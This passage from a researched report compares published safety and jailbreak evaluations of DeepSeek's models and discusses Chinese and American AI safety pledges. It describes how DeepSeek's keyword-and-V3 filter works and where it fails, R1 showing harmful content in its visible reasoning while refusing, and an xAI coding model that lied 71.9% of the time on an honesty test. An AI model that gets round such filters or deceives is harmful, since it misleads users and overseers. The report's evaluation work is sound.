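| GPT-4o | 92.2 | 22.0% | 30.4% |
| Qwen2.5 (Alibaba) | 95.3 | 13.8% | 29.7% |

The two figures of 85.9 for unfiltered R1 match by coincidence. Higher numbers are better on the benchmarks but worse in the jailbreak test.

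DeepSeek's filter first compares each user's message with a list of keywords. If the message matches, the filter sends the conversation to V3, another DeepSeek model, which checks R1's answer against 11 standards to determine whether to withdraw it. Under jailbreaks, the filtered service refused 87% of requests and gave unsafe answers to 4.3%, a lower rate than for plain questions. This is probably because jailbreaks often contain telltale wording, and DeepSeek instructs V3 to look for manipulation. But the jailbreak templates were fixed in advance, so the results don't show how well the filter would work against someone who adapts an attack to it.

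The benchmark average overstates the safety of unfiltered R1. Guo and colleagues gave separate scores with and without the filter for only one of the six benchmarks, HarmBench, which Cisco had also used. R1 scored 89.3 on HarmBench with the filter and 35.0 without. The other five scores are the same in both averages, so the average falls by only nine points although the HarmBench score falls by 54.

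The researchers attributed R1's poor HarmBench result to copyright, because R1 wrote out song lyrics when asked. That can't easily explain a 65% failure rate, since copyright is one of HarmBench's seven categories and would have to make up nearly two-thirds of the requests to cause that many failures by itself. R1's visible reasoning also contributed to the result. When the researchers graded only the final answers, the score rose to 58. Zhou and colleagues had also found harmful information in R1's reasoning when its final answer was a refusal.

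Guo and colleagues also wrote that R1 did "exceptionally well" on questions about illegal and criminal behaviour, but this is true only with the filter. Without it, 28.9% of R1's answers to these questions were unsafe, the highest share of any model they tested.

DeepSeek advised developers who offer R1 to their own users to add a filter like its own, and published the instructions it gives V3 so that others could copy them. The advice was useful, but it came eight months after DeepSeek released R1's weights.

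### Do these results agree with the American ones?

DeepSeek's jailbreaking results for R1 largely agree with those of outside testers. Its figure of 86% is not far below Cisco's 100%, or the 94% that CAISI reported for R1-0528. Cisco and DeepSeek also ranked the models in the same order, with OpenAI's o1 series the hardest to jailbreak, followed by Claude, GPT-4o and R1, although they tested different versions of o1 and Claude.

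The two tests' results differ most for GPT-4o, which complied with 86% of Cisco's requests but gave unsafe answers to only 30% of DeepSeek's questions. Cisco's program searched for a wording that worked on each request, while DeepSeek paired its questions with templates at random. OpenAI may have already trained GPT-4o to resist many of those templates.

DeepSeek's claim that R1 is about as safe as GPT-4o holds for plain questions, where the gap of three percentage points could be due to chance, but not for jailbreaks, where unfiltered R1 gave unsafe answers almost three times as often as GPT-4o. DeepSeek admits in the main paper's ethics statement that R1 can be jailbroken, but gives that figure only in the supplement.

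GPT-4o also had an advantage because DeepSeek tested the American models with their companies' filters on. Its unfiltered results for R1 therefore have the same weakness as CAISI's comparison. But DeepSeek also tested R1 with a filter, which CAISI didn't, and with filters on all the models, R1 came out slightly ahead of Claude and o1. DeepSeek had an obvious interest in that result. KELA had used old jailbreaks successfully on DeepSeek's chatbot in January 2025, so either the filter was weaker then or it missed those attacks.

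The evaluation doesn't address Anthropic's claim about biological weapons, because DeepSeek reported no separate refusal rate for that subject and no test of how much R1 could help someone with laboratory work or planning.

Clark had told Congress in June that the "main area" in which Anthropic saw signs of intervention in DeepSeek's models was making them follow CCP doctrine. Guo and colleagues' account of R1's training weakens that claim. They report that DeepSeek also tried to make R1 safer, using 106,000 prompts with answers labelled safe or unsafe to build a system that rewarded the model for safe answers. However, DeepSeek used these rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final stage of training.

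It isn't clear how much DeepSeek tested R1 before releasing it. The published comparison includes Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, and some benchmark scores collected that April, so at least part of the testing took place after R1's release.

### A pledge, but no policy

In June, Clark contrasted DeepSeek with "all U.S. frontier AI Labs". He was right that DeepSeek had published no policy on testing and safeguards, but he left out a pledge it had signed six months earlier.

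DeepSeek was one of 17 Chinese companies that signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments in December 2024. The English text from the China AI Industry Alliance (2024) lists it as "Beijing DeepQuest", a literal translation of its Chinese name, and Singer (2025) confirms in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* that DeepSeek signed. The companies promised to set up safety teams, have experts attack their models before each release or update, protect data and infrastructure, tell the public about their models' limits and risks, and do safety research. They also promised "appropriate safety measures for open-source initiatives", which applied directly to R1 when DeepSeek released it a month later.

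A signed pledge like this differs from a published company framework mainly in being less specific. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), the frameworks usually describe the abilities that would make a model dangerous, the protection each would require, and the conditions under which the company would stop. The Chinese pledge called for DeepSeek to define "realistic safety risk baselines" but didn't set any, so it contained no rule that outsiders could use to show that releasing R1 was a breach.

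The international pledge that companies made in Seoul in May 2024, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), was stricter on this point. It required each signatory to publish a framework for severe risks before the next summit, in France in February 2025. Singer found much of the language in the two pledges similar, but the Seoul pledge concentrated on red lines. He suggested that Beijing might see red lines as too restrictive while it was promoting AI for economic growth. Zhipu (now Z.ai) was the only Chinese developer to sign the Seoul pledge at the time.

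The Chinese pledge may still carry more weight than a voluntary promise would in the United States. CAICT, the state think tank behind it, belongs to the industry ministry. Singer noted that earlier pledges from the same alliance had led to binding rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes.

### Did every American lab have a policy in June 2025?

All the leading American labs had published frameworks except xAI, which had only a draft. METR (2025) counted twelve companies with published frameworks in March, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta but no Chinese company. It also counted xAI's draft, but Gallagher writes in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that the draft "largely consisted of placeholders". xAI published a fuller version only in August. So Clark was wrong to say "all", unless he didn't count xAI as a frontier lab or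 accepted an unfinished draft.

In June 2025, xAI was in much the same position as DeepSeek. It had signed a pledge, in its case the one from Seoul, but had not finished a framework. *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports* (Nolan, 2025) reports that after the model's release, xAI adviser Dan Hendrycks said the company had tested it for dangerous capabilities but gave no results.

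xAI's case shows that a safety framework is worth having even when a company ignores it. In August xAI wrote that it would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on a particular honesty test. A week later it released a coding model that lied 71.9% of the time, and argued that the limit didn't apply to coding. Gallagher could identify this as a breach because xAI had published a numerical limit, but DeepSeek's pledge contains no numbers, so nobody can check it in the same way.

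CAICT relaunched the Chinese commitments in July 2025 and added a promise to join international discussions of AI safety. Sources disagree about whether DeepSeek was still involved. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) reported that five new companies had joined the original 17, which suggests that DeepSeek was still a signatory. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (2025) said DeepSeek was "conspicuously absent" from the second round. Both could be right if the organizers kept the old names on their website without asking those companies to sign again. CAICT also published 43 examples of how companies were carrying out the commitments, but Concordia AI found them too generic to show what any single company did.

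### What Chinese officials and researchers said

China's commerce ministry replied directly to the accusation that DeepSeek had copied American models, but Chinese officials mostly spoke about safety in general terms. At a conference in Shanghai in July 2025, Premier Li Qiang said that humans should always control AI. Yu Xiaohui, who heads CAICT, the organization behind DeepSeek's pledge, shared Anthropic's general worry, warning at the same event that people could misuse advanced AI for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

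Chinese researchers had also begun to study these dangers. During the conference, the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory published a risk assessment of 18 leading Chinese and foreign models. It covered biological and chemical risks, hacking, deception and other dangers, and used testing software from Britain's AI Security Institute. AI Frontiers reported that Clark saw the work as a sign that Chinese and Western testers were converging on the same risks and methods. The laboratory and Concordia AI also wrote a framework for managing severe risks, which DeepSeek could have adopted or adapted as the policy Clark said it lacked.

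Chinese law already required DeepSeek, like other developers of public chatbots, to register its chatbot with the government, which no American federal law required of OpenAI. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* compared the process to licensing. By the end of 2024 the government had registered 302 AI systems. The registration tests cover content, discrimination and other domestic concerns, so passing them is little evidence of whether a model would help someone make a weapon.

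Chinese and American ideas of a "safe" model only partly overlap. According to Jackson (2025), in *Huawei Unveils ‘Safe’ DeepSeek Model to Meet China’s AI Content Rules*, Huawei and Zhejiang University presented DeepSeek-R1-Safe in September 2025, a version of R1 meant to avoid incitement to crime, toxic speech and "politically sensitive content". One of the 11 standards in DeepSeek's own filter prohibits advice on making weapons and drugs, and another requires answers to comply with local policies and laws. A filter like this could make the chatbot both safer and more heavily censored.

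### From R1 to V4 Pro

No tester has published results for all four of DeepSeek's main models on the same questions. Any trend has to be inferred from different tests, so it is uncertain.

| Model | Plainly worded harmful requests | Attack success rate under jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| R1, January 2025 | Answered most of Anthropic's questions on biological weapons | 100% (Cisco); 86% unsafe answers (Guo and colleagues) |
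| R1-0528, May 2025 | Refused 4 of Anthropic's 24 questions | 94% (CAISI) |
| V3.1, August 2025 | Refused 5.6% of SecureBio's 398 biology questions | |
| V4 Pro preview, April 2026 | Refused every request from FAR.AI | 98–100% (*Security Stress Test*) |

FAR.AI sent V4 Pro requests about weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and terrorism. The model kept nearly all its ability in biology, chemistry and coding when jailbroken.

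The improvement in direct refusals is probably real but smaller than the table suggests. SecureBio's specialist questions are harder to recognise as dangerous than an openly malicious request. In CAISI's evaluation of GLM-5.2, the Chinese comparison models, apparently including V4 Pro, answered more of the sensitive biology questions than GLM-5.2 did, which also suggests that V4 Pro doesn't refuse everything.

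There is no sign of progress on jailbreaks. These attacks differ too much to say whether V4 Pro is slightly better or worse than R1, but a success rate of at least 98% leaves little room for it to be worse. FAR.AI's result is also hard to reconcile with the 4.3% that DeepSeek reported for R1 with its filter, because FAR.AI sent its attacks through DeepSeek's official API. DeepSeek may run the filter only on its chatbot, or the filter may fail against these attacks.

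DeepSeek has become more open about testing. In early 2025 it had apparently published no safety evaluation of R1, but in 2026 it commissioned Concordia AI's report on V4 Pro. That report found that adding guardrails improved safety, which is consistent with DeepSeek's own results for R1.

### Did the criticism change anything?

V4 Pro's better refusals came after a year of American criticism, but the timing is weak evidence that the criticism caused them. R1-0528, which DeepSeek released almost four months after Cisco's test, still answered most of Anthropic's questions and complied with nearly all of CAISI's jailbroken requests. V3.1 followed in August with one of the lowest refusal rates SecureBio recorded. If the criticism had an effect, it took more than half a year to show in the models.

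The pattern of improvement also fits poorly with the idea that DeepSeek was responding closely to its critics. Cisco and CAISI had concentrated on jailbreaks, and V4 Pro was no better at resisting those. DeepSeek may have tried to fix both problems and managed only the easier one, since it is much simpler to train a model to refuse openly malicious requests than to recognise every disguised one. But if it had been following the criticism closely, it would probably have started with jailbreaks that were already public, such as the one from V3.2 that still worked on V4 Pro.

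Other causes are at least as plausible. Business customers want models that won't embarrass them, Chinese regulators were paying more attention to misuse, and safety training was improving across the industry. Z.ai had attracted much less of this criticism than DeepSeek, yet its GLM-5.2 also refused most plainly malicious hacking requests in CAISI's tests. *Nature*'s reviewers may also have influenced DeepSeek, at least in what it published. The journal released the peer review file with the paper, so readers can check whether the reviewers asked for safety tests.

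DeepSeek's internal records would be the best evidence of whether the criticism affected its models, especially if they showed when and why it added new refusal training. Because DeepSeek has published the weights, outsiders can also put the same harmful requests to every version since V3 and see when refusals rose, then do the same with models from Chinese companies that American developers mostly ignored. If DeepSeek's refusals rose earlier or faster than those companies' did, particularly on biological weapons, the criticism probably had some effect. If all the companies improved together, it probably made little difference.
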